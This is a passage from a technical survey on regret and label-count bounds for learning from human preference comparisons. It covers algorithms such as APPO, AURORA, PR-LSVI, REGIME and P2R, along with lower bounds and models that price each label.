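For linear rewards, with τ and D both of order d, the gap-dependent bounds become A²d³/Δ for regret and A³d⁵/Δ² for labels. With A = d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the label bound is 10 billion, compared with 10,000 for APPO on the same terms. However, AURORA's bound covers the regret of both answers and does not require Δ. Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that, even without prompts, their regret bound of A³/Δ exceeds the best known rate by a factor of A². The constants are also large. With two answers, squared loss and δ = 0.05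 in each probability bound, the explicit version of the √T bound exceeds the largest possible regret until T passes about 100 million.

For a language model, A is the number of possible answers, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. A developer could have the model propose a few answers and run AURORA on those, but regret would then measure the learner only against the best of them.

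AURORA also has a guarantee when no single gap holds for all prompts. Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the prompt's gap is at most ε. For the most favourable ε, which the learner doesn't need to know, regret is at most of order T_ε·τ + A²τ²D/ε, and the number of labels is at most of order T_ε²·τ/A + A³τ³D²/ε². A near-tie on a single prompt could make APPO's label bound useless, but it adds little to these bounds if the prompt appears only once. However, the T_ε² term makes AURORA's label bound useless unless T_ε is below about √T, which is 1,000 rounds in a million. The square has the same origin as the third power of A, because the proof counts every round as labelled once near-ties push the total width past its threshold.

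Exact ties are a particular problem for AURORA, which tries to narrow the candidates down to one. With a rich class of functions, labels will never settle which of two equally good answers is better, so AURORA keeps requesting labels for that prompt without reducing regret. APPO can ignore ties, because showing either answer adds no regret. Such ties are common in text, since a model can often phrase the same answer in several equally good ways.

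Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with H steps by running one copy of AURORA per step. At each step, an expert compares two single actions by how well the expert would do after each one. The main terms of both bounds grow by a factor of H. If the expert has room for improvement in every state, the learned policy eventually outperforms the expert on average.

### A lower bound on labels

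Suppose two answers differ in reward by a small amount Δ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, estimating this difference to within a standard error of Δ takes about 4/Δ² labels. A learner with far fewer labels is close to guessing, and a wrong guess adds Δ to the regret in every round. If Δ = T^(−a), where T is the number of rounds, finding the better answer takes on the order of T^(2a) labels, and failing to find it can add as much as T · T^(−a) = T^(1−a) to the regret.

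Sekhari and colleagues make this precise by taking a problem in which some answer falls short of the best by Δ and then raising that answer's reward by 2Δ, so that it becomes the best. A learner that shows the answer in more than half the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the original problem. If it shows the answer less often, it loses at least TΔ/2 in the altered problem. Only labels involving that answer can distinguish the two problems, and each carries information of order Δ². The result has two parts:

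- Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AT) on some problem, so a cannot exceed 1/2.
- If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √A · T^(1−a) on every problem, it requests at least order T^(2a) labels on some problem with a gap of order √A · T^(−a).

The proof starts with directly observed rewards and then extends the result to comparisons. A learner that observes rewards can simulate a comparison by trying both answers, seeing which earned more, and flipping a coin for ties. Learning from comparisons therefore cannot be fundamentally easier than learning from rewards.

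For T = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, the trade-off looks like this.

| a | Regret, T^(1−a) | Labels, T^(2a) | Share of rounds labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 3,980 | 63,100 | 6.3% |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

In every row, regret equals T divided by the square root of the number of labels, so halving the regret takes four times as many labels. The last step, from a = 0.4 to a = 1/2, cuts the regret by three quarters but takes 16 times as many labels.

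The table shows how the two quantities scale, not their expected values at a million rounds. The proof uses a problem with a gap of 40√A · T^(−a). For two answers and a = 1/4, this gap exceeds 1, the whole range of rewards, until T passes about 10 million. Even then, the proven minimum for two answers is only about 1/16,000 of T^(2a).

The exponents are tight. APPO's threshold rule attains them for every a up to 1/2 when d and κ are fixed, and PR-LSVI, an algorithm for whole trajectories, also matches them. AURORA has no setting for choosing a. It is always designed for regret of order √T and may label every round to achieve it.

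A similar trade-off appeared in forecasting well before RLHF. In label-efficient prediction, a forecaster guesses the next element of a sequence and sees the true value only if it asks, which it can do only a limited number of times. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005), Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz proved matching upper and lower bounds on the best possible excess error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a bound of order T · √(log n / k) for this kind of problem, where n is the number of actions and k the number of queries. With k = T^(2a), this is again T^(1−a), up to the logarithm. The algorithm decides when to ask by flipping a biased coin, without measuring uncertainty. Random timing therefore gives the same exponents as a careful rule in the worst case, although each query in this setting reveals more than a comparison does.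 Rules like those of APPO and AURORA save labels mainly on problems that are easier than the worst case.

The exponents depend on what a query reveals. The same paper proves a further regret bound, of order T² · log n / k², for queries that reveal to the learner the best action for the current round before it acts. At a = 0.4 in the table, with 63,100 queries, the regret would be about 250 instead of 3,980, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

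### Why a fixed gap changes the picture

APPO's label bound, d²/Δ², does not grow with T. This is compatible with a minimum of T^(2a) labels because APPO's bounds hold Δ fixed, while the minimum applies to problems whose gap shrinks as T increases. On a problem with Δ = T^(−a), APPO's bound also gives T^(2a) labels for fixed d. APPO's constant regret is compatible with the lower bound on regret for the same reason.

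Sekhari and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for a fixed gap Δ. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, then for large enough T it needs at least order A/Δ² labels. Their proof gives a stronger bound of order A · log T / Δ².

Even this logarithm is compatible with APPO's constant bound. APPO needs to know Δ in advance, so it does not achieve low regret on problems with smaller gaps. Its guarantee also allows a fixed probability of failure, say 5%. If a failure means committing to an answer that is worse by Δ, expected regret can grow by 0.05Δ per round. Reducing the failure probability to 1/T removes this growth but enlarges the confidence radius and adds a factor of log T to the number of labels.

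### Putting a price on each label

A trade-off between two quantities does not tell a developer which point to choose. A price does. Let each label cost c, in the same units as reward, and suppose the learner asks until it can detect differences of size ε. This takes about 1/ε² labels, after which it loses at most ε per round. The total cost is roughly

Tε + c/ε².

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε = (2c/T)^(1/3), with (T/2c)^(2/3) labels and a total of about 1.9 · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For a million rounds and c = 1, the learner asks for 6,300 labels and loses 12,600 in reward, for a total of 18,900. Spending on labels is always half the lost reward. If labels become eight times as expensive, the learner asks for a quarter as many and the total doubles. If c is below 1/(2√T), or 0.0005 here, the learner should ask for a label in every round.

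The lower bound on labels already implies that no algorithm can improve on the power T^(2/3) in the worst case. If an algorithm's worst-case regret grows faster than T^(2/3), lost reward alone exceeds that order. If it grows more slowly, the algorithm needs more than order T^(2/3) labels on some problem. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved a sharper bound that includes the price, c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their learner chooses among several arms and pays c each time it wants to see the reward. In the proof, every arm is a fair coin except one, whose expected reward is higher by (c/T)^(1/3)/2. The learner either buys too few observations to find this coin reliably or spends on the order of c^(1/3) · T^(2/3) on them.

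A simple rule, which Tucker and colleagues call Fixed-N, attains the same order. It runs a standard bandit algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most M√n, collects labels in the first (TM/2c)^(2/3) rounds, and then continues without labels. The rule requires that average regret does not get worse once the labels stop. Tucker and colleagues expect this of popular algorithms such as Thompson sampling, but not of most algorithms with a separate exploration phase. Fixed-N uses the same number of labels no matter how easy the problem is.

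A learner can also spread its labels across the run. In *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022), the learner divides the T rounds into blocks of k and pays c for feedback in one random round of each block. If its regression method has regret r(T) with free feedback, its regret plus payments is at most k · r(T/k) + cT/k. For r of order √T, the best block length is about c^(2/3) · T^(1/3), and the total is again of order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For c = 1 and a million rounds, the learner buys about one label per hundred rounds.

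### Deciding when to stop paying

In 2014, Seldin and colleagues studied bandits in which the learner can pay to observe rewards, including those of arms it did not choose. Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier presented a variant at a NeurIPS workshop in 2016, in which the learner can pay only for the reward of its current action. The published version, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), explains why a price raises worst-case regret from √T to T^(2/3). Separating two arms that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials. With free feedback, each trial of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret, so the total is about 1/Δ. With paid feedback, each trial costs c however close the arms are, so the total is about c/Δ².

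They also argue that the best strategy is to pay to observe rewards for a while and then stop permanently. A learner that declines to observe a reward learns nothing, so it faces the same decision in the next round with less time left to use the information. The argument assumes that the learner faces the same arms in every round. It fails when prompts change, because the learner may still be unsure about a new prompt. This is why APPO and AURORA decide in each round whether to request a label.

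The usual exploration rules, optimism and Thompson sampling, do not settle when to stop paying for observations, because paying to observe an arm always looks worse by c than choosing the same arm without paying. Calculating the immediate value of one more observation makes the learner stop too soon, because a single observation usually leaves the preferred arm unchanged and so seems to have no value. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change which arm the learner prefers, and pay only if their combined price is below a multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations over 10,000 rounds with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance was steadier across prices.

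In tasks with many steps, some rewards are not worth observing at any price. For example, every chess game begins from the same position, so a reward attached to that position cannot affect the choice of moves. In a small test environment with many such unavoidable states, rules that estimated the value of observing each reward did better than rules that observed every state equally often. In another environment, they requested too many observations and did worse, while never observing rewards did remarkably well when the price was high. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation. Comparing trajectories avoids part of this waste, since any reward that two trajectories share cancels from their difference.

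*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) followed up with a method that searches ahead through possible observations. According to Tucker and colleagues, the amount of computation this required limited the original bandit tests to 40 time steps.

Tucker and colleagues' own adaptive rule, Worth-it-Width, stops buying labels when further ones would cost more than committing to the wrong arm. It tracks an upper bound on how much better any other arm could be than the one it would commit to. With k arms and failure probability δ, it commits once this bound falls below (8c · log(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3). For two arms, c = 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.05. The rule's regret, including payments, is of order k · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

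For changing contexts, they propose a heuristic without a proven regret bound: ask for a label if it would reduce an upper bound on all remaining regret by more than c. Over 1,000 rounds on data from Yahoo's front page, the heuristic performed as well as a linear model that was trained in advance on all the data and charged nothing for it. Fixed-N did poorly because it asked for more labels than it needed. In simulations with two arms, the rule of Krueger and colleagues committed earlier than the new heuristic but chose the wrong arm more often. These errors mattered little when the run was short and the gap between the arms was small, but they mattered more as either grew.

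### Fixed budgets and prices

Suppose two answers differ by 0.001, each label costs 1 and the run lasts a million rounds. Identifying the better answer takes about a million labels, at a total cost of about a million, while choosing the worse answer in every round loses at most 1,000. A learner that pays for its labels should pick either answer and stop asking. AURORA would keep asking because its rule depends only on whether the best answer is still in doubt, and APPO would too if its threshold were set for this gap. Counting labels separately from regret is enough to compare such algorithms, but not to decide when another label is no longer worth its cost.

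The value of a label also depends on how many rounds remain. A label in the last round cannot improve any later choice, so a learner that pays for labels will not buy it. APPO and AURORA, however, request labels in the last round under the same conditions as in the first.

With a fixed budget, the developer has already paid for N labels, so leaving some unused saves nothing and the learner should use them all where they help most. If the run then doubles in length, N stays the same and worst-case regret, which is of order T/√N, doubles. If each label has a price instead, the learner buys 59% more labels for the longer run, and the total cost rises by only 59%.

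Choosing the price c is hard when reward is an abstract score, but the total is not very sensitive to the choice. If the developer sets c eight times too high, the smallest difference the learner detects is twice as large as it should be, and the total at the true price is 42% above the minimum. If c is eight times too low, the total is 67% above the minimum.

### Unequal prices

A person can check a short factual answer in seconds, while a long proof or legal argument may take an expert hours. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) let the price of a label depend on the action. They first prove that with a fixed set of actions, the learner loses nothing by buying all its labels first and then committing to one action. The learner can simulate any other strategy, carry out its labelled rounds at the start, and then commit to an action drawn at random from those the strategy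 would have played without labels. The expected cost is the same as that of the original strategy.

If actions are unrelated, the worst-case total is of order S^(1/3) · T^(2/3) up to logarithms, where S is the sum of the prices of one label for each action. If a label costs 1 for each of 49 actions and 100 for a fiftieth, S is 149. A learner that treated every label as costing 100 would have a sum of 5,000 and a bound about three times as high. When all prices are equal, the bound also improves on the earlier ones of Tucker and colleagues, growing with K^(1/3) rather than K^(2/3) for K actions.

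When the gaps are fixed, the total grows only with log T, as it does without prices. An action with gap Δ and label price c contributes (Δ + c)/Δ² to the coefficient of log T. For Δ = 0.1 and c = 1, this is 110, compared with 10 if labels were free.

If similar actions have similar rewards, labels for cheap actions can help predict the rewards of expensive ones. Schur and colleagues replace S with a quantity that is large only when the expensive actions are hard to predict from the rest. Their algorithm, C3-GP, compares the action that currently looks best with others that could plausibly be better, and prioritizes labelling the cheaper ones. In a simulation where the expensive actions were easy to predict, its total cost stayed nearly constant as the price of labelling them rose, while the costs of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width increased. It also beat both on power-plant data with 16 actions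 and label prices between 1 and 5. These experiments used numerical rewards, not human comparisons.

The problem changes when the learner can choose between an expert and an AI system as the labeller, because the same pair then has two prices. Schur and colleagues distinguish their model from multi-fidelity bandits, in which the learner can buy a cheaper but usually noisier or biased signal. Noise alone is easy to account for. If an AI label costs 1% as much as an expert's and carries a quarter of the information, the same information costs 4% as much, and the total in the formula above falls by a factor of about three. Bias is harder. Suppose the AI system overrates long answers by 0.05. The learner may then keep choosing a long answer that is up to 0.05 worse than a short one, however many AI labels it buys. Over a million rounds, the loss can reach 50,000. With expert labels at a price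 of 1, the total would be about 18,900, so the learner would still need experts for the close decisions.

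## Comparing trajectories of many steps: the PR-LSVI algorithm

A learner that compares single answers can choose which two a person sees, but in a task with many uncertain steps it can choose only the policies, and chance decides part of each trajectory. Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. In each of H steps, the learner observes a state and takes an action, which together determine a reward between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of the next state. The learner knows neither the rewards nor these transition probabilities. Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration), learns such tasks from comparisons alone. By their account, it was the first to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T.

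### One label for a whole sequence

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one trajectory is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards, so the learner cannot tell from a label how the reward was divided among the steps. Wu and Sun give the example of a two-step trajectory with a total reward of 1, which may have earned 1 and then 0, or 0.5 in each step. This ambiguity does not affect the final choice of policy, because a policy's value depends only on total rewards. But it rules out the standard exploration methods of reinforcement learning, which add a bonus based on the uncertainty about each action in each state.

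If reward is linear in known features of the state and action, and a trajectory's feature vector is the sum over its steps, the learner can measure its uncertainty about a pair of trajectories with the matrix V and the length u(z), as APPO does. For example, suppose one action earns an unknown reward a in the first step, another earns an unknown reward b in the second, and 99 labels compare a trajectory containing both actions with one containing neither. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 about a + b but 0.71 about each of a and b alone. Adding the two single-step figures gives 1.42, which is 14 times the uncertainty about a + b.

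A correct bonus for a trajectory is therefore not a sum of bonuses for its steps. Dynamic programming, which finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, needs an objective that adds up over steps, so it can't be used here and the learner has to search over whole policies. Even with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to assign an action to each state at each step. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour note in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that maximising a bonus of this kind is computationally intractable even when the set of states is finite.

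### Earlier bounds and the search over policies

Two earlier algorithms had low regret but required this search. *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2021) presented one, whose regret is of order κd√T according to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. As Wu and Sun describe it, the learner keeps a set of policies that may still be optimal and looks for the two whose expected features differ most in uncertain directions. Dynamic programming cannot find this pair, and the set may be exponentially large.

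*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) allows general classes of preference functions and transition models. Its algorithm, PbOP, estimates preferences and transitions by least squares, then applies MaxInP's selection rule to whole policies instead of answers. When preferences are linear in d_T features and transitions are linear in d_P features, PbOP's regret is of order d_P√(HT) + d_T√T. The paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to √H and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient. A person's preference may depend on the whole trajectory in any way, so the search has to include policies that react to the full history.

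PbOP's regret is measured in winning probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with PR-LSVI's, which is measured in reward. Suppose one policy always earns a total of 1, while another earns 4 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.2, but under the Bradley-Terry model it loses 53% of comparisons with the first. PbOP would favour the first policy and PR-LSVI the second.

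### One round of PR-LSVI

Wu and Sun assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in a known vector of d features. A task with finitely many states and actions fits, with d equal to the number of state-action pairs. Linearity means that the expected value of the next state is also linear in the features, so the learner can estimate it by regression without modeling the transitions.

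1. The learner fits a reward vector θ̂ to all labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, using the difference between the two trajectories' summed features.
2. It draws a random reward vector from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance s²V⁻¹, where s is a noise scale.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it regresses the estimated value of the next state on the current features and adds normal noise to the coefficients. An action's value is its reward under the vector from step 2 plus this noisy future value. If the learner has too little data on an action, it substitutes the largest future reward possible.
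4. The new policy takes the highest-valued action in each state. The learner runs it once, and runs the previous round's policy once for comparison.
5. The learner calculates how much two further reward vectors, drawn as in step 2, would disagree on average about the reward difference between the two trajectories. If the average exceeds a threshold ε, it asks for a label and adds the pair to V.

The learner records the transitions from the new policy's trajectory in every round, so it keeps learning how the environment behaves even when it doesn't ask for a label.

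The difference between two such draws is normal, so the average disagreement in step 5 is (2/√π) · s · u(z), or about 1.13 · s · u(z). PR-LSVI therefore applies APPO's threshold rule, with Γ equal to about 0.89 · ε/s. Wu and Sun suggest estimating the average from a sample of random reward vectors. This also works for nonlinear models, which have no matrix V. PR-LSVI labels the same pair that it tests, so the derivation of its label count does not have the gap found in APPO's.

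### Noise in place of a bonus

The random vector in step 2 gives every action in every state a definite reward, so a trajectory's total is a sum over steps and dynamic programming works as usual. The noise in a pair's reward difference has standard deviation s · u(z), which is proportional to the uncertainty about the whole pair. In the example above, the sampled values of a and b are each off by about 0.71s, but the errors nearly cancel, so a + b is off by only about 0.10s. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) had used normal noise of this form for a learner that sees each trajectory's total reward as a number.

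Wu and Sun set s equal to the confidence radius of the reward estimate, so the error in the estimated reward difference of a given pair is at most one standard deviation of the noise. A normal draw is more than one standard deviation above its mean 16% of the time, so the random reward is optimistic about a given pair in roughly one round in six, whereas a bonus would make it optimistic in every round.

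A regret bound can be proved even if only some of the draws are optimistic. If a share p of the draws overstates the best policy's value, that value is at most the average of those draws. Their average can exceed the average of all draws by at most 1/p times the typical spread. As data accumulate, the spread shrinks, and so does the amount by which the best policy's value can exceed the average of all draws.

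A normal vector with d components has a length of about √d times its scale, so the drawn reward vector can lie √d times further from θ̂ than the confidence radius. The policy in step 4 maximises value under that vector, so it may exploit errors that inflate its estimated value. The proof has to allow for this, which adds a factor of √d to the reward error.

### The previous policy as comparator

Labels reveal only differences in reward, so the learner may have a good estimate of how much better one policy is than another without knowing the value of either. Wu and Sun therefore apply optimism to the new policy's advantage over the comparator. In an optimistic round, the new policy's estimated advantage is at least the best policy's true advantage, so the new policy falls short of the best policy by at most the error in its own estimated advantage. The learner runs both the new policy and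 the comparator, so a label on their trajectories helps to reduce this error.

The argument requires the learner to choose the comparator before it draws the noise. If the same noise influenced both policies, it could raise their estimated values together, and the advantage might never be optimistic. The previous round's policy meets this condition. Because the comparators are then the same sequence of policies one round late, counting both trajectories simply doubles the regret, apart from the first and last rounds.

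A fixed comparator would also be independent of the noise, but unless it was optimal, it would add the same loss in every round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a fixed comparator, such as a pretrained model or a policy already approved as safe, in a setting where several unreliable sources supply the labels. When both trajectories are drawn from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did, they become more alike as the policy becomes more deterministic, and comparing them reveals less. Wu and Sun suggest that practitioners pair the newest policy with an older one.

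### The size of the bounds

Let B be an upper limit on the length of the true reward vector, and let γ = √(κ + B²). With high probability, PR-LSVI achieves

regret Õ(εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³), with Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²) labels.

The first term covers rounds without a label. In such a round, the uncertainty about the two trajectories is at most about ε/s. A draw can be wrong by about s√d times that amount, so the loss is of order ε√d.

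With the other quantities fixed, setting ε = T^(−a) for a between 0 and 1/2 gives regret of order T^(1−a) and uses on the order of T^(2a) labels. These exponents match the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, which applies here because a contextual dueling bandit is the special case with a single step. Long trajectories and unknown transitions therefore do not change the tradeoff between labels and regret as T grows.

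They do greatly increase the other factors. Take a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, so that d = 20 and κ is about 150. Once the features are scaled as the theorem requires, B can be as large as 22, which makes γ about 26. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the last term of the regret bound is then about 10¹⁹. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round, so the theorem guarantees nothing until T passes about 10¹⁸. With the prescribed settings, the substitution in step 3 also keeps assigning an action the largest possible future reward until the learner has tried that action about 260 billion times in the same state and step. A practical version would need much smaller noise and a looser cutoff, and the proof would no longer cover it.

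Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose, and the label bound certainly is. APPO's counting argument applies directly to step 5 and limits the number of labels to order d/Γ². Since Γ is about ε/s and s is of order γ√d, this limit is of order d²γ²/ε², compared with d⁴γ⁴/ε² in the theorem. In the small example, the theorem's bound is larger by a factor of about 260,000.

The slope of the preference curve remains a problem even with the smaller count, because γ² includes κ, which grows exponentially with H if every step can earn a reward of up to 1. At H = 10, the theorem's γ⁴ multiplies the number of labels by at least 480 million. The exponential factor disappears if a trajectory's total reward stays between 0 and 1 regardless of its length.

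### Thompson sampling for nonlinear models

Wu and Sun's second algorithm, PbTS (preference-based Thompson sampling), does not need linear features. It starts with a prior probability distribution over possible reward functions and transition models, and updates it on the data with Bayes' rule. In each round, the learner draws one reward function and one transition model from the updated distribution (the posterior), finds the best policy for that pair, and compares it with the previous policy. The learner asks for a label if the reward difference between the two policies' trajectories varies by more than ε, on average, between two reward functions drawn from the posterior.

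This is Thompson sampling, and it needs no bonus or enlarged noise. Given the data, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution, so the best value under the sampled model equals the true best value on average. The learner's expected loss therefore comes from the gap between the chosen policy's value under the sampled model and its true value.

PbTS's regret has one term of order εT and two of order √T. The first √T term grows with H² and the eluder dimension of the transition models, and the second grows with κ and the eluder dimension of the possible reward differences between two trajectories. The number of labels is of order κ²/ε², multiplied by other measures of the reward class. With ε = T^(−a), PbTS has the same exponents of T as PR-LSVI, provided the eluder dimension does not grow with T.

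These are Bayesian bounds, which average regret over problems drawn from the prior. An average regret of 1,000 is consistent with a regret of 1,000,000 on a problem whose prior probability is 0.1%. The bounds also assume that the learner starts with the correct prior. Sampling exactly from the posterior of a nonlinear model is usually infeasible. Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data and picks one of them at random. It has performed well on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, but the theorem assumes exact sampling.

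### Posterior sampling since 2025

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues separate learning the reward from learning the transitions. Their algorithm, RPO (randomized preference optimization), draws a reward vector much as PR-LSVI does, then passes it to any reinforcement-learning method that can find a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. It compares this policy with the previous one and obtains a label in every round. Regret is of order √(κd³T), so the power of d falls from 3 to 3/2, and the transitions need not be linear. But PR-LSVI's regret includes the loss from learning the transitions, while RPO's excludes the trials that the reinforcement-learning method uses to do this. RPO requires each policy to be within 1/√T of the best for the drawn reward. At the usual rate of 1/ε² trials for accuracy ε, each call to the method could take on the order of T trials.

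Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample a value function directly, without a separate reward function. They also use the previous policy as comparator and label every round. Their Bayesian regret is of order H√T, multiplied by κ and by measures of the complexity of the value-function class. The main analysis assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, although they argue that estimates would also work. Their algorithm also needs a function class enlarged to include every posterior it might encounter. They concede that this enlargement can make even a finite class so rich that the regret bound grows in proportion to T.

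Feng and Fu mistakenly state that κ = 2 for the Bradley-Terry model. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ is at least 4, and it grows exponentially with H over their range of reward differences. The stated value obscures this exponential factor in their bound. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) adds offline comparisons to posterior sampling but evaluates only the final policy.

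In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) point out that the linear model is restrictive because the number of features it needs can grow with the number of states. Their algorithm, PROSTO, assumes only that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action, with smoothness defined by a known kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs). In each round, PROSTO draws the reward noise twice, independently, and computes one policy from each draw, instead of comparing a new policy with the previous one. Both policies come from the same distribution, so they have the same expected regret.

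PROSTO runs in polynomial time, but its regret can grow almost as fast as T. For a kernel of smoothness ν and inputs with m coordinates, let p = 1 + 2ν/m. The bound is then of order

T^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))),

with a factor κ in front. With ν = 2.5 and m = 2, this is about T^0.80, and halving the average regret per round takes about 33 times as many rounds. With m = 10 it is about T^0.97, and halving the average takes about a billion times as many. At the √T rate, it would take four times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible, and PROSTO has no rule for skipping labels.

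*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (October 2026) suggests another way to avoid searching through policies one by one. It represents each policy by its expected feature vector, which turns the task into a linear bandit over those vectors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves regret of order √T, multiplied by a polynomial in d and H, even when an adversary chooses the losses. However, its learner observes each trajectory's total loss as a number, whereas a comparison reduces two such totals to a single bit.

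## Collecting trajectories first and asking for labels later

PR-LSVI needs human labels only to learn the reward, so it can learn how its environment behaves from unlabeled trajectories too. A learner can also finish exploring before it requests any labels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proposed such an algorithm, REGIME, in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and proved that the number of labels it needs does not depend on how complicated the environment is. The guarantee covers only REGIME's final policy.

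### Choosing a set of questions in advance

The matrix V and the uncertainty u(z) depend on which pairs the learner asks about, but not on the answers. A learner can therefore calculate how much a set of comparisons would reveal before asking for any labels, and choose the set accordingly, which statisticians call experimental design. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty over all pairs. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible reward vectors. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that both criteria lead to equally good designs if the learner can divide its labels among the pairs in any proportion. With n labels and a negligible λ, the largest uncertainty is then √(d/n), so bringing it down to 0.1 in ten dimensions takes 1,000 labels.

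Suppose 99% of the available pairs have feature difference (1, 0), the rest have (0, 1), and the learner can request 100 labels. If it picks pairs at random, it has a 37% chance of never getting a label for the second kind, which would leave its uncertainty in that direction at 1 (with λ = 1). A design splits the labels evenly between the two kinds and reduces the uncertainty in both directions to 0.14.

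### How REGIME works

In tasks with many steps, the learner can choose only policies, so it must first learn which features each policy tends to produce.

1. The learner explores without labels and fits a model of the transitions. The model must be accurate enough to predict the average feature vector of every policy under consideration.
2. Using only this model, it finds the two policies whose average feature vectors differ in the most uncertain direction. It adds the difference to V as if it had a label, and repeats the search until it has N pairs of policies.
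3. It runs each pair of policies once, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
4. People label all N pairs.
5. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and outputs the policy with the highest estimated reward under its model.

In linear Markov decision processes, the learner can avoid estimating the transition model. It treats each coordinate of the feature vector as a reward and estimates how much of that reward each policy would collect. To gather data for these estimates, it rewards visits to states and actions whose features are poorly covered by the data so far.

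The same trajectories can serve several reward functions, such as one for speed and another for safety, although each needs its own labels. The weak point is step 2, which searches over policies to maximise the same kind of bonus that made earlier algorithms intractable. REGIME therefore saves labels but relies on a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

### Counting interactions and labels separately

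Take a task with S states, A actions and a reward that is linear in d known features. To output a policy within ε of the best, REGIME needs

Õ((S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²) pairs of trajectories and Õ(κ²d²/ε²) labels,

leaving out the number of steps and the limits on the size of the features and rewards. The term S²Ad is the price of learning the transitions, which the learner can observe without anyone's help. People only have to supply information about the reward, and the number of unknowns there depends on d. By the calculation of Zhan and colleagues, the *Dueling RL* algorithm needs as many labels as trajectory pairs, so its label count includes both terms.

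The table shows both label counts for 10,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features. The figures omit constants and logarithms, and each has to be divided by ε².

| Reward range R | κ | Labels, REGIME | Labels, *Dueling RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 10,300 | 20 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million | 20 billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 194 billion | 214 billion |

At R = 10, most of the labels are needed because the preference curve is flat at its ends, and the saving shrinks to about 10%. (The table uses e^R in κ, where Zhan and colleagues use e^(2R), because total rewards between 0 and R can differ by at most R.) The saving also shrinks when the reward is as complicated as the environment. If every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, then d = SA, and REGIME saves a large share of the labels only when S is well above κ², which at R = 5 means far more than 23,000 states.

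To avoid the exponential factor in R, Zhan and colleagues also consider a person who compares two actions in the same state by how well the best policy would do after each. This replaces R in the exponent with the largest loss from one wrong action, which is often much smaller because a good policy can recover from a mistake. If a trajectory's reward can reach 10 but one wrong action loses at most 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5.1. However, the person has to know how optimal play would continue, whereas in AURORA's version the expert only has to judge their own play.

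### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, leave the exploring to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. Their preference-to-reward interface, P2R, sits between this algorithm and the labellers. It starts by running a random policy once and keeping the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. It also keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory τ, there are two cases:

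- If all the functions in the set nearly agree on the reward difference between τ and τ₀, P2R returns that difference without asking anyone.
- If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the logistic curve, returns it, and drops the functions that no longer fit.

The rewards P2R returns are all too low by the reward of τ₀, but shifting every trajectory's reward by the same amount does not change which policy is best.

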